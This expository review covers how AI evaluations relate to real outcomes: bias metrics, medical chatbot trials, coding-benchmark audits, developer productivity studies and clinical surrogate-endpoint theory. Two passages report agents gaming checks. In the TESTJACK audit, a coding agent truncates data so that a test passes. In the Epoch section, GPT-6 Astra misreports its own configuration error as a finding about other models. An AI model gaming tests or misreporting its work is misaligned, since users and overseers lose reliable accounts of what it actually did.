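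Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2022), in *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations*, compared the two kinds of measure across 19 language models, including versions of BERT and GPT-2. Their intrinsic measures included CEAT, which extends WEAT to such models, and ILPS, which measures how much mentioning a group raises the probability of a word such as "happy". Their extrinsic measures included how often a classifier wrongly labelled harmless text about a group as toxic, and the toxicity and sentiment of text the models generated. They calculated each measure for several groups and used the variance across the groups as the model's bias score.

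Of the 24 correlations between these two intrinsic measures and the extrinsic measures of toxicity and sentiment, 13 were negative. Cao and colleagues then looked for mismatches between the intrinsic and extrinsic measures. CEAT used pleasant and unpleasant words, but most of the extrinsic measures concerned toxicity, so the researchers replaced CEAT's words with ones typical of toxic and non-toxic comments. The table shows the correlations before and after this change.

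| Extrinsic measure | Gender | Race | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms on the Jigsaw dataset | −0.12 → 0.04 | −0.06 → 0.08 | 0.28 → 0.42 |
| False alarms on the HateXplain dataset | −0.12 → 0.17 | −0.05 → 0.49 | 0.23 → 0.43 |
| Toxicity of generated text | 0.21 → 0.91 | 0.41 → 0.41 | 0.19 → 0.56 |

Eight of the nine correlations rose. By contrast, the correlation with the sentiment of generated text fell from −0.03 to −0.46 for gender and from 0.67 to −0.18 for race, but rose for religion. This is roughly what we would expect if an intrinsic score predicts only the harm described by the words used to compute it.

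Matching other details had smaller effects. StereoSet, an intrinsic test of stereotypes, correlated at −0.18 with stereotypes about race in generated text. The correlation was 0.08 when both measures covered the same racial groups and 0.02 when both used sentences from the same source, neither distinguishable from zero. Cao and colleagues concluded that the measures need not correlate even after such corrections.

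Katô and Miyao could not reliably detect a moderate correlation, because only 12 of the 19 models were suitable for generating text, and with 12 models a correlation has to reach about 0.58 to be significant. They add that none of the models had been debiased, so the study did not deliberately create a wide range of bias levels. Measuring bias by the variance across groups also discards its direction, so two models equally biased against different groups can have the same score.

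Extrinsic scores also depend on choices unrelated to a model's internal associations. When Cao and colleagues raised GPT-2's sampling temperature, which makes its output more random, the share of its sentences with negative sentiment rose from 4.6 to 15.6 per cent.

### The same text

Orgad and Belinkov (2022), in *Choose Your Lenses*, isolated the effect of the text used for the intrinsic measurement. They studied models trained, with various methods of reducing gender bias, to predict people's occupations from short biographies. The intrinsic measure was how easily another program could extract a person's gender from a model's internal representations. An earlier study by Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov had taken this measurement on the same biographies used to measure bias in the occupation predictions, and found that it explained 57 per cent of the variation in one extrinsic measure.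 When Orgad and Belinkov used WinoBias sentences for the intrinsic measurement instead, it explained 2.5 per cent.

The composition of the test data can also change an extrinsic score. In the original set of biographies, the precision gap between women and men tended to favour women in occupations with a higher share of women, with a correlation of 0.71. When Orgad and Belinkov kept the same training data but balanced the numbers of women and men in each occupation of the test set, the correlation became −0.80 or −0.89, depending on the balancing method.

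Suppose, as a simplified example, that the test set contains 900 female and 100 male nurses, and 10,000 women and 10,000 men in other jobs. The model recognises 90 per cent of the female nurses and 70 per cent of the male ones, and wrongly labels 2 per cent of the other women and 0.5 per cent of the other men as nurses. Its precision is 80 per cent for women (810 of 1,010) and 58 per cent for men (70 of 120). If the evaluator keeps only 100 of the female nurses, precision for women falls to 31 per cent (90 of 290), and the gap reverses although the model's behaviour has not changed.

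A model's internal associations can still affect its output. *The Birth of Bias* (2022) reports that altering gender bias in the input embeddings of a small language model changed its bias downstream. But such associations can be poor predictors of bias in an application when other influences, such as the fine-tuning data, also vary. An evaluator can improve the prediction by matching the measure's groups, words, text and type of harm to the application, but this requires knowing the application and having suitable test data. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues point out that testing the application directly may then be no more work.

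### Short tests and realistic tasks

Many evaluators test chat models for bias by asking them short questions. Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in Language Models*, describe how this has blurred the line between intrinsic and extrinsic measures. For example, an evaluator can read the probability that the next word after "accountant is" will be male directly from the model, which looks intrinsic, or estimate it by sampling many completions, which looks extrinsic. Some researchers now call any test before fine-tuning intrinsic, even if the model is answering questions.

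Lum and colleagues think it matters more whether a test resembles real use than whether it involves a task. Google and Anthropic reported PaLM 2's and Claude's results on BBQ, a set of questions designed to elicit stereotypes. Answering these questions is a task, but few users would ask a model to guess whether an unnamed girl or boy is better at mathematics.

Lum and colleagues examined whether short tests predict bias in more realistic tasks, using three sizes of Llama 2 and four of Flan-PaLM. The short tests used sentence beginnings such as "accountant is" and questions based on WinoBias, which the studies of embeddings had used as the outcome to be predicted. For the realistic tasks, the models wrote bedtime stories about a child who grows up to have a certain job, profiles of imaginary users of a product, and reading exercises for English learners. The researchers covered 40 occupations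 and counted pronouns to classify each text's character as male or female.

They used three measures. The stereotype score is the difference in probability between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical results. The other two depend on $q_i$, the probability of a male result for occupation $i$. The probability of a female result is $1 - q_i$, so the difference between them is $2q_i - 1$. With $n$ occupations,

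$$\text{neutrality} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |2q_i - 1|, \qquad \text{skew} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (2q_i - 1)$$

The best neutrality score is 0, despite the name. If a model makes every character male in half of the occupations and female in the other half, neutrality is 1 but skew is 0. If it makes all the characters male, both are 1.

Of the three Llama 2 sizes, the 13-billion-parameter model showed the least bias on every short test. In the realistic tasks, it was the least biased in only two of nine comparisons, on neutrality in the reading exercises and on skew in the bedtime stories. Choosing a model at random would identify the least biased one in three of nine comparisons on average. The Flan-PaLM models showed a similar pattern. Results also varied across the realistic tasks, so a low score for bedtime stories did not guarantee a low score for user profiles.

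Nine overlapping comparisons among three models are too few to rule out a modest relation. Sampling also affects the scores, which are based on 30 generated texts per occupation for each Llama 2 model. A model that chose male and female characters with equal probability would still get a neutrality score of about 0.15, because chance rarely produces exactly 15 of each. The short tests do not have this problem, since their scores are calculated directly from the model's probabilities. Llama 2 and Flan-PaLM are also several generations old, so the results are weak evidence of how biased current chat models are.

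Lum and colleagues recommend a separate evaluation for each use, based on a harm that the evaluator can describe. For example, bedtime stories in which engineers are almost always men could influence which jobs a child considers possible. Lum and colleagues wrote the prompts themselves instead of collecting them from users, so even their realistic tasks are stand-ins for a model's behaviour in deployment.

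## From benchmark scores to results in use

Even a realistic benchmark usually gives a model the whole problem and scores its answer automatically. In use, a person decides what to tell the model and what to do with its answer. The answer may also have to meet standards that no automatic test covers, and it is often only one step in a longer task. Researchers have measured how much each of these differences matters, mostly in medicine and programming.

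### People in the loop

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chat models help people decide what to do about symptoms. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, with causes ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. They revised each one until they agreed which course of action was right, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions each scenario could indicate.

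Bean and colleagues then randomly assigned 1,298 people living in the UK to four groups. Three groups used a chat model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Participants chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered. Each group provided 600 responses.

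When the models answered the full scenarios alone, they named at least one relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases and chose the right action in 56.3 per cent. Participants using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5 per cent of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2 per cent. The control group chose the right action about as often, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the participants using a model. In this trial, the models' medical knowledge did not help participants identify relevant conditions or choose the right action.

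The transcripts show that the models mentioned relevant conditions less often when a participant described the symptoms. Participants then left many of these conditions out of their answers.

| Model | Named a relevant condition alone | Mentioned one in conversation | Chose the right action alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

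In 16 of 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out necessary information, and only seven of these participants added more later. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34 per cent were relevant. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 39 per cent were relevant, so they chose among the suggestions hardly better than chance. The models were also inconsistent. Two participants described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, but one received advice to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

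Part of the gap between 94.9 and 34.5 per cent may come from the scoring. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it matched the doctors' list, which favours a model that lists many possibilities over a participant who lists one or two. Scoring the choice of action does not have this problem, and the gap there was much smaller.

Bean and colleagues also checked whether two tests without human participants would have predicted the participants' results. For the first, they took 236 questions about the conditions in the scenarios from MedQA, a benchmark of medical licensing exam questions. The models' accuracy on these questions was largely unrelated to the participants' results, and in several cases the model scored above 80 per cent while the participants' success rate was below 20 per cent. In the second test, another language model played the patient. These simulated patients named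 a relevant condition in 60.7 per cent of cases, far more often than people did. Their results for each scenario weakly predicted which action people would choose, but not whether people would name a relevant condition.

Both comparisons were between scenarios, so they show that the cheaper tests could not identify which illnesses users would find difficult. The trial included only three models, so it gives little evidence on whether models with higher MedQA scores are more useful to patients. The models date from 2024, and Bean and colleagues leave open whether better ones would narrow the gap. A model that asked about missing symptoms, as a doctor does, might at least reduce the first loss.

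### Wrong passes and wrong failures

A benchmark's scoring can also be wrong. In a typical programming benchmark, a coding agent (a model that edits files and runs programs with little supervision) receives a description of a bug or a new feature and succeeds if its code passes a fixed set of tests. *TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) audited 4,487 successful attempts by Claude, GPT and Gemini models on five such benchmarks.

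One method uses an AI agent to compare each attempt with the task description and write new tests for requirements that the original tests may have missed. A new test counts against the attempt only if the attempt fails it, the benchmark's reference solution passes it, and a second agent confirms that the description requires the tested behaviour. In one case, an agent had to produce compressed data smaller than an earlier version. It cut off the end of the data, which satisfied the original test but left the data unusable.

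| Benchmark | Successful attempts | Share that broke a requirement | Success rate before audit | Success rate after audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 43.5% | 45.7% | 25.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 7.6% | 80.5% | 74.4% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 751 | 29.2% | 51.4% | 36.4% |
| SkillsBench | 55 | 18.2% | 64.7% | 52.9% |
| SWE-Marathon | 28 | 53.6% | 35.4% | 16.5% |
| All five | 4,487 | 34.4% | 50.6% | 33.2% |

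DeepSWE accounts for most of the attempts, so the overall figure of 34.4 per cent mainly reflects that benchmark. Its tests were written from scratch to avoid this kind of weakness. The audit examined only successful attempts, so it could lower a success rate but never raise it.

The share of wrong passes also depends on how strictly an auditor reads an ambiguous task. Yao and colleagues tried a simplified version of the audit on three of the benchmarks, reusing each new test on other attempts at the same task. This version rejected 64 per cent of the successful attempts. The full audit rejected 43 per cent, including only about half of those the simplified version had rejected. Yao and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to vague task descriptions.

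Tests can also fail correct code. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, about 30 per cent of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken. Some tests require details that the task description doesn't mention, so correct code fails, while others check so little that incomplete code passes. Five software engineers reviewed each suspicious task and judged 249 to be broken. A separate review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, found 200.

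The best models' success rate on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. If 30 per cent of the tasks are broken, a model scoring 80.3 per cent must have passed at least a third of them. OpenAI had recommended the benchmark as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified, but withdrew the recommendation after the audit.

Similar errors occur in tests of computer-use agents, which operate websites and desktop programs. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) examined 150 attempts that five benchmarks had recorded as failures, and judged 15.3 per cent of these verdicts to be wrong. The agent had succeeded in 10.7 per cent of the attempts, and the task was impossible in 4.7 per cent. One of the impossible tasks asked for the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery.

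If an agent fails 40 per cent of its tasks and 10.7 per cent of those failures are really successes, its score is about 4 percentage points too low. The error rate ranged from none of 24 attempts on WorkArena to more than a fifth on WebArena and AssistantBench, though each figure is based on only about two dozen attempts. Dong and colleagues did not examine any recorded successes, so it is unclear from their results whether the benchmark scores are too low or too high overall.

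### Code that passes but is not accepted

The maintainers of a software project, who decide which changes to include, may reject code that works. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) compares maintainers' decisions with automatic scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source projects. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, recruited four maintainers from three of these projects. They reviewed 296 changes written by five models, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one.

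The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and this time accepted only 68 per cent of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so that a raw rate of 34 per cent became 50 per cent. The adjusted rates were on average 24 percentage points below the automatic scores, compared with 35 points before the adjustment. Even after the adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

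Some rejected changes did not solve the problem or broke other code, but others worked and were rejected because they were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. This helps explain why Yao and colleagues found that only 7.6 per cent of successful attempts on the same benchmark broke a requirement. They tested a newer model and asked a narrower question. Passing the tests seems to be fairly good evidence that a change does what the task asks, and much weaker evidence that a maintainer would accept it.

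The gap can also affect a choice between models. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had almost equal test results, each passing on 60 to 63 of the 95 tasks in the study, but GPT-5 was substantially weaker on code quality.

METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review, and better instructions might have solved many of the problems. The newest model in the study came out in September 2025, so the gap may have changed since. METR found weak evidence that maintainers' acceptance rates were rising more slowly than test scores, but the difference was not significant when the analysis included only models that led the field at their release.

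### The work around the task

A model that writes good code may still save its users little time. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial run at METR between February and June 2025. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and were randomly allowed or forbidden to use AI tools on each one. They mainly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. The leading models of the time could solve 40 to 52 per cent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified.

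Tasks took 19 per cent longer when developers could use AI (95 per cent confidence interval 2 to 39 per cent). The developers had expected to finish 24 per cent faster, and afterwards still believed AI had reduced their time by 20 per cent. Users' own estimates were therefore no better than benchmark scores as a surrogate for time saved. Becker and colleagues caution that AI might have helped more elsewhere, because their developers had on average five years' experience with their projects and the projects had high quality standards.

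That slowdown is now mainly of historical interest. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The time per task fell by 18 per cent for the ten developers who returned from the first trial (with an interval from a 38 per cent decrease to a 9 per cent increase) and by 4 per cent for the new developers (from a 15 per cent decrease to a 9 per cent increase).

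METR considers these estimates unreliable, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50 per cent of those who did said they had withheld tasks they did not want to do without AI. The trial therefore probably missed the tasks on which AI helped most. Some participants also worked on other things while an agent was running, which made it hard to record how long each task took. METR believes AI was probably saving developers more time by early 2026 than a year earlier, but the trial gives little evidence of how much.

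Time per task also doesn't measure how much software gets finished. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers from the same week a year earlier. The table shows the estimated effect of adopting three kinds of tool: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that complete whole tasks independently.

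| Measure of output | Level relative to no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (recorded sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180 per cent and releases by only 30 per cent. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to work that people still have to do at the later stages, such as reviewing code and preparing a release. They model each stage as combining the output $X$ of the previous stage with human effort $H$:

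$$Y = \left(aX^{\rho} + (1-a)H^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma - 1}{\sigma}$$

Here $a$ is the weight of the previous stage's output, and $\sigma$ measures how easily one input can replace the other. They estimate $\sigma$ at 0.25, which makes $\rho$ equal to −3. If both inputs start at 1 and have equal weight, doubling $X$ raises the stage's output by 21 per cent. A tenfold increase raises it by 26 per cent, which is about the most that any amount of code can add unless human effort also increases.

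The study was not a randomised trial, and developers may adopt a tool just as they start a busy project. Demirer and colleagues tried to rule this out by matching developers on their activity over the previous 12 weeks, and by checking that the same method found no such effect for coding tools without AI. Their data exclude most software that companies write for internal use, and they could judge quality only indirectly.

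They also looked at four large app marketplaces, where the number of new apps had generally grown since mid-2025. Total use of new apps in their first three months had not increased in any of the four. Either the additional apps were poor or users had not yet discovered them, and it is impossible to tell which from the data.

### Tests made from real work

Benchmark scores can still indicate which models will do better at real work. The research group Epoch AI tests models on tasks its staff regularly do, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. It scores each model by the share of the criteria for human employees that the model's work meets. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest of six models, both averaging 65 per cent.

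The two models that did best at Epoch's tasks also led the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, as Lee reported in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. If the index were unrelated to performance at these tasks, the top two of the six models would match only one time in 15. This is modest evidence that the index helps identify the best models for such work.

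It is much weaker evidence of whether the models' work is good enough. Hong and colleagues would have rejected or revised every piece of work behind the 65 per cent scores. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but set their token limit too low, so 22 per cent of the runs produced no answer. It then reported this as a finding about those models' abilities. The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as data analysis, than on those requiring judgement. Epoch had removed one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that step.

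Newer models did not change the overall result. In November 2026, Hong reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models, including the two that by then led the index, met Epoch's standard for employees.

An overall score can also hide differences between fields. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, tested models on 206 professional tasks in 11 fields, including law, finance and chip design. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly at software engineering. Lee found a similar pattern in Epoch's index, where GPT-6 Astra led overall but scored 164 on software engineering, behind Fable 5.1's 167. A company that mainly needs programming would have chosen the wrong model if it had relied on the overall ranking.

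Evaluators also disagree about which work a general test should represent. Kan and colleagues criticise GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, for selecting fields by their share of the economy. They argue that the best models are too expensive for many tasks, so a test should focus on the fields where those models will have the greatest effect. That seems reasonable for tracking the most advanced models, but such a score would be a poor guide to their effect on the whole economy.

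### Reweighting a benchmark to match preferences

Instead of writing new tasks, evaluators can change how much each existing question counts. Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences*, tried this with published results for 4,576 models on six benchmarks. If $x_{i,m}$ is model $i$'s score on question $m$, its reweighted score is

$$s_i = \sum_m w_m x_{i,m}$$

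The method learns the weights $w_m$ from pairs of models whose order of preference is known. For each pair in which model $i$ is preferable to model $j$, it tries to minimise

$$\ln\left(1 + e^{-(s_i - s_j)}\right)$$

Suppose model A answers only the first two of three questions correctly and model B answers only the third, but users prefer B. If each question has a weight of 1, A leads by 2 to 1 and the loss for this pair is 1.31. If the first two questions each have a weight of 0.5 and the third has a weight of 2, B leads by 2 to 1 and the loss falls to 0.31. Adjusting the weights to reduce the loss over many pairs gives more weight to the questions that best distinguish preferred models from others.

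Gutierrez and colleagues took the preferences from reward models, not directly from users. Reward models learn from examples to predict which answers people would prefer. Here they graded the evaluated models' answers on IFEval, a benchmark of following instructions. Gutierrez and colleagues treated the resulting ranking as the outcome and reweighted the 21,065 questions in the other five benchmarks. The table shows rank correlations for models with at least 70 billion parameters, which the method had not used to learn the weights.

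| Quality and reward model | Equal weights | Best single task | Learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, ArmoRM | 0.15 | 0.49 | 0.71 |
| Helpfulness, GPT2 | 0.04 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| Honesty, ArmoRM | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| Honesty, DPA | 0.19 | 0.49 | 0.66 |

The ordinary average predicted these preferences poorly, even though the individual questions contained useful information about them. Range restriction probably explains part of this. When the comparison included all models above 30 billion parameters, the correlation between the ordinary average and ArmoRM's helpfulness ranking rose from 0.15 to 0.33.

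The benefit of reweighting depended on the reward model. For the GPT2 reward model, learned weights were hardly better than using the single most predictive of the 52 benchmark tasks. Good results also required about 1,000 models and 5,000 questions, far more models than most companies could ask their users to compare. Twenty models were enough when the researchers chose them with knowledge of the results, but nobody has shown how to identify such a set in advance. The weights also still need testing against the choices of real users, because simulated patients were a poor substitute for real ones in the medical trial.

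## When a surrogate can replace the outcome

A developer who rewrites a chatbot's prompt or replaces its model needs to know whether users will be better off. An offline evaluation runs both versions on stored inputs and can finish within hours. An online test (or A/B test) randomly assigns live users to the two versions and may take a week or more. The offline score can replace the online test only if changes that raise the score also improve the outcome for users. Medical researchers face the same problem when they judge a drug by a blood test or a scan instead of waiting to see whether patients live longer.

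### Surrogates in clinical trials

Ross Prentice proposed the first formal criteria for a surrogate in 1989. Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision‐making*, explain that a surrogate meets Prentice's definition if a test for an effect on the surrogate is also a valid test for an effect on the true outcome. The treatment must affect the surrogate, and the surrogate must predict the outcome. In addition, someone who knows a patient's surrogate value must learn nothing more about the outcome from knowing which treatment the patient received. If $Y$ is the outcome, $S$ the surrogate and $Z$ the treatment, this last condition is

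$$P(Y \mid S, Z) = P(Y \mid S)$$

A surrogate often fails to replace the outcome because a treatment can affect the outcome in ways that bypass the surrogate. In 1987, researchers began the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial to test whether drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats prevent sudden death after a heart attack. Patients with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die of heart disease, and the drugs suppressed the irregular beats. But *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* reports that an interim analysis in 1989 found higher mortality with two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, than with a placebo.

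Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. A treatment improves the surrogate, a better surrogate goes with a better outcome, and yet the treatment makes the outcome worse. Shafie Khorassani, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk*, list three ways it can arise:

- The treatment has a direct effect on the outcome that opposes its effect through the surrogate.
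- Some other factor influences both the surrogate and the outcome, so they correlate without one causing the other.
- The treatment improves the surrogate in some patients and the outcome in different ones.

In a 2018 review, Ehud Reiter applied the medical analogy to language software, treating the translation score BLEU as a surrogate for how useful a system is to people. He found support for using BLEU to diagnose problems in translation systems, but not for using it to evaluate other kinds of generated text or to test scientific hypotheses.

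### A score that rewards length

A perfect correlation can mislead a developer. Suppose users' satisfaction with an answer equals its quality minus half its length, while an automatic judge's score equals its quality plus its length. All answers from the current version have a length of 1, so satisfaction and score vary only with quality and correlate perfectly. A new prompt then adds one unit of length without changing the quality, which raises the judge's score by 1 and lowers satisfaction by 0.5.

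| Answer | Quality | Length | Judge's score | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, current version | 4 | 1 | 5 | 3.5 |
| B, current version | 6 | 1 | 7 | 5.5 |
| A, new version | 4 | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| B, new version | 6 | 2 | 8 | 5 |

Within each version, length is constant, so score and satisfaction correlate perfectly. But the new prompt raises every score by 1 and lowers satisfaction by 0.5. Prentice's last condition fails, because a score of 7 corresponds to a satisfaction of 5.5 in the current version and 4 in the new one.

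The judge's usefulness depends on what developers change. The score and satisfaction always move in the same direction if the changes affect only quality, and in opposite directions if they affect only length. If the effects on quality and length are independent and vary equally, the effect on the score explains a tenth of the variation in the effect on satisfaction.

### Two levels of validity

Marc Buyse, Geert Molenberghs and other statisticians distinguish between individual-level and trial-level validity. A surrogate is valid at the individual level if patients with better surrogate values tend to have better outcomes. It is valid at the trial level if treatments with larger effects on the surrogate tend to have larger effects on the outcome. Researchers measure trial-level validity by collecting data from many randomised trials and calculating $R^2$, the share of the variation in treatment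 effects on the outcome that is explained by treatment effects on the surrogate.

*Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) describes a breast cancer surrogate whose link to the outcome was strong for individual patients but weak across trials. Some patients who receive drugs before surgery have no tumour left by the time of the operation. In data from 12 trials with 11,955 patients, these patients had a 56 per cent lower rate of relapse or death than the others. Yet a drug's effect on the share of patients with no remaining tumour explained only 3 per cent of the variation in its effect on survival without relapse (95 per cent confidence interval 0 to 25 per cent).

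One explanation is that patients with less dangerous cancers do better on both measures, whatever drug they receive. Doctors may also respond to the surrogate by giving stronger treatment after surgery to patients who still have a tumour. If these patients catch up, the first drug's advantage disappears.

Trial-level validity can also change over time. In an analysis of 10 trials in advanced colorectal cancer, treatment effects on time to disease progression explained 98 per cent of the variation in treatment effects on survival. In a later analysis of 22 trials, they explained 46 per cent. Buyse and colleagues suggest that better treatments had become available to patients whose disease had progressed, so the first treatment had less influence on how long they lived.

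Weir and Taylor rank the evidence for surrogates from weakest to strongest. Biological plausibility comes first, then an association between patients' surrogate values and their outcomes, then randomised trials that measure effects on both. Germany's Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care considers a validation highly reliable only if the lower end of the confidence interval for $R^2$ is at least 0.72. By analogy, most of the correlations between models' benchmark scores and later results are evidence of the second kind. They show how existing models differ, but not what happens when a developer changes one of them.

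### Treating each product change as a trial

Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, applies trial-level validity to products that use language models. The true eval effect of a product change, $\tau_S$, is the average change in quality over all the tasks the offline evaluation could draw on. Its true online effect, $\tau_Y$, is the average change in the user outcome that a sufficiently large online test would measure. For a customer-support assistant, the evaluation might record whether each sampled reply resolves the problem correctly, while the online outcome is whether customers manage without a human agent and do not return within seven days.

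A developer who sees only the eval effect needs to know how likely the online effect is to be zero or negative. Agreement between an automatic judge and human graders does not give this probability, nor does a benchmark's ability to rank models. Schultzberg's Proposition 1 proves, with two constructed cases, that Prentice's criteria do not give it either.

In one case, every change raises the average score by either 1 or 2 points. For both sizes of gain, half of the changes improve the outcome by 1 and half worsen it by 1. Within each online test, a user's outcome depends on the version only through the score, so Prentice's condition holds exactly. But the effect of each point on the outcome differs between changes and can be negative. A developer therefore faces a 50 per cent risk of harm whether the score rises by 1 point or 2.

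In the opposite case, each change has the same average effect on the score and the outcome, so the eval effect predicts the online effect perfectly. But each user's score also contains random noise unrelated to the outcome. Knowing which version a user received therefore still helps to predict the outcome for a given score, and Prentice's condition fails. Ordinary offline evaluation can't test this condition, because the scores come from stored inputs while the outcomes are measured on live users.

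### Removing the noise from past tests

The relation between eval and online effects has to come from past changes for which a company measured both. Both measurements contain sampling noise, which makes the relation look weaker than it is. If the noise in the two measurements is independent, the observed $R^2$ approaches

$$R^2_{\text{observed}} = \kappa_S\,\kappa_Y\,R^2, \qquad \kappa = \frac{\text{variance of true effects}}{\text{variance of true effects} + \text{variance of noise}}$$

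In Schultzberg's running example, the true eval effects have a variance of 4 and noise adds 1, so $\kappa_S$ is 0.8. The true online effects have a variance of 0.09 and noise adds another 0.09, so $\kappa_Y$ is 0.5. A true $R^2$ of 0.6 then appears as 0.24, so a company might wrongly discard a useful evaluation.

The correction subtracts the known noise variances from the observed variances. In simulations with 200 past changes, a true $R^2$ of 0.5 and as much noise as true variation, the uncorrected estimate averaged 0.13 and the corrected estimate averaged 0.53, but single estimates were typically off by 0.17.

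### Ship, reject or test

Schultzberg turns the corrected relation into a decision rule. It ships a change without an online test if the estimated risk of no benefit is at most $\alpha$, rejects the change if the chance of a benefit is at most $\alpha$, and otherwise sends it to an online test. If the effects follow a normal distribution, the risk for a measured eval effect $x$ is

$$P(\tau_Y \le 0 \mid x) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{m(x)}{\sqrt{v}}\right)$$

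$$m(x) = \mu_Y + \frac{\Omega_{SY}}{\Omega_{SS} + \sigma_S^2}\,(x - \mu_S), \qquad v = \Omega_{YY} - \frac{\Omega_{SY}^2}{\Omega_{SS} + \sigma_S^2}$$

The true effects of past changes have means $\mu_S$ and $\mu_Y$, variances $\Omega_{SS}$ and $\Omega_{YY}$, and covariance $\Omega_{SY}$. The noise variance of the new evaluation is $\sigma_S^2$, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The expected online effect is $m(x)$, and $v$ is the remaining uncertainty.

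In the running example, the average change raises the eval score by 0.5 percentage points and the share of problems resolved by 0.05 points. This gives $m(x) = 0.05 + 0.093(x - 0.5)$ and $\sqrt{v} = 0.216$. An eval gain of 2 points predicts an online gain of 0.19 points, with a 19 per cent risk of no benefit. With an eval gain of 4 points, the risk falls to 4 per cent. A developer who follows the rule with $\alpha$ at 10 per cent ships changes that gain at least 2.94 points on the eval and rejects those that lose at least 3.02.

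| True $R^2$ | Eval gain needed to ship (points) | Shipped | Rejected | Sent to an online test | Shipped changes without benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4.84 | 2.6% | 0.4% | 97.0% | 7.1% |
| 0.6 | 2.94 | 13.7% | 5.8% | 80.5% | 4.9% |
| 0.9 | 1.85 | 27.3% | 16.0% | 56.7% | 3.0% |

Even with an $R^2$ of 0.9, far higher than most product teams could expect, more than half the changes still need an online test. Adding eval tasks helps somewhat by reducing the standard error of the eval effect. At an $R^2$ of 0.6, halving that error lowers the shipping threshold from 2.94 to 2.36 points.

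These figures assume that the company knows the true relation. When Schultzberg estimated it from 200 simulated past changes and set $\alpha$ to 5 per cent, an average of 3 per cent of shipped changes had no benefit, but the share exceeded the 5 per cent limit in 13 per cent of the simulated histories.

### When the rule fails

The rule also assumes that past and future changes are of the same kind. Pooling two kinds of change can create a correlation that exists within neither. Suppose prompt edits lower both the score and the outcome by 3 points on average, while model replacements raise both by 3. If the effects on score and outcome are uncorrelated within each group and each has a variance of 1, the pooled $R^2$ is 0.81, although the score is no help in telling a good prompt edit from a bad one. Including a wide range of models strengthens the correlation between loss and benchmark accuracy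 in much the same way.

A company may also have run online tests only on changes that had passed an earlier offline check. The observed effects then vary less, and the noise correction can subtract too much. In one of Schultzberg's examples, this makes a true $R^2$ of 0.6 appear as 1. The rule can also fail when the changes include a hidden group with a weaker relation between surrogate and outcome. When such a group made up a fifth of the simulated changes, 26 per cent of shipped changes had no benefit, against a limit of 10 per cent.

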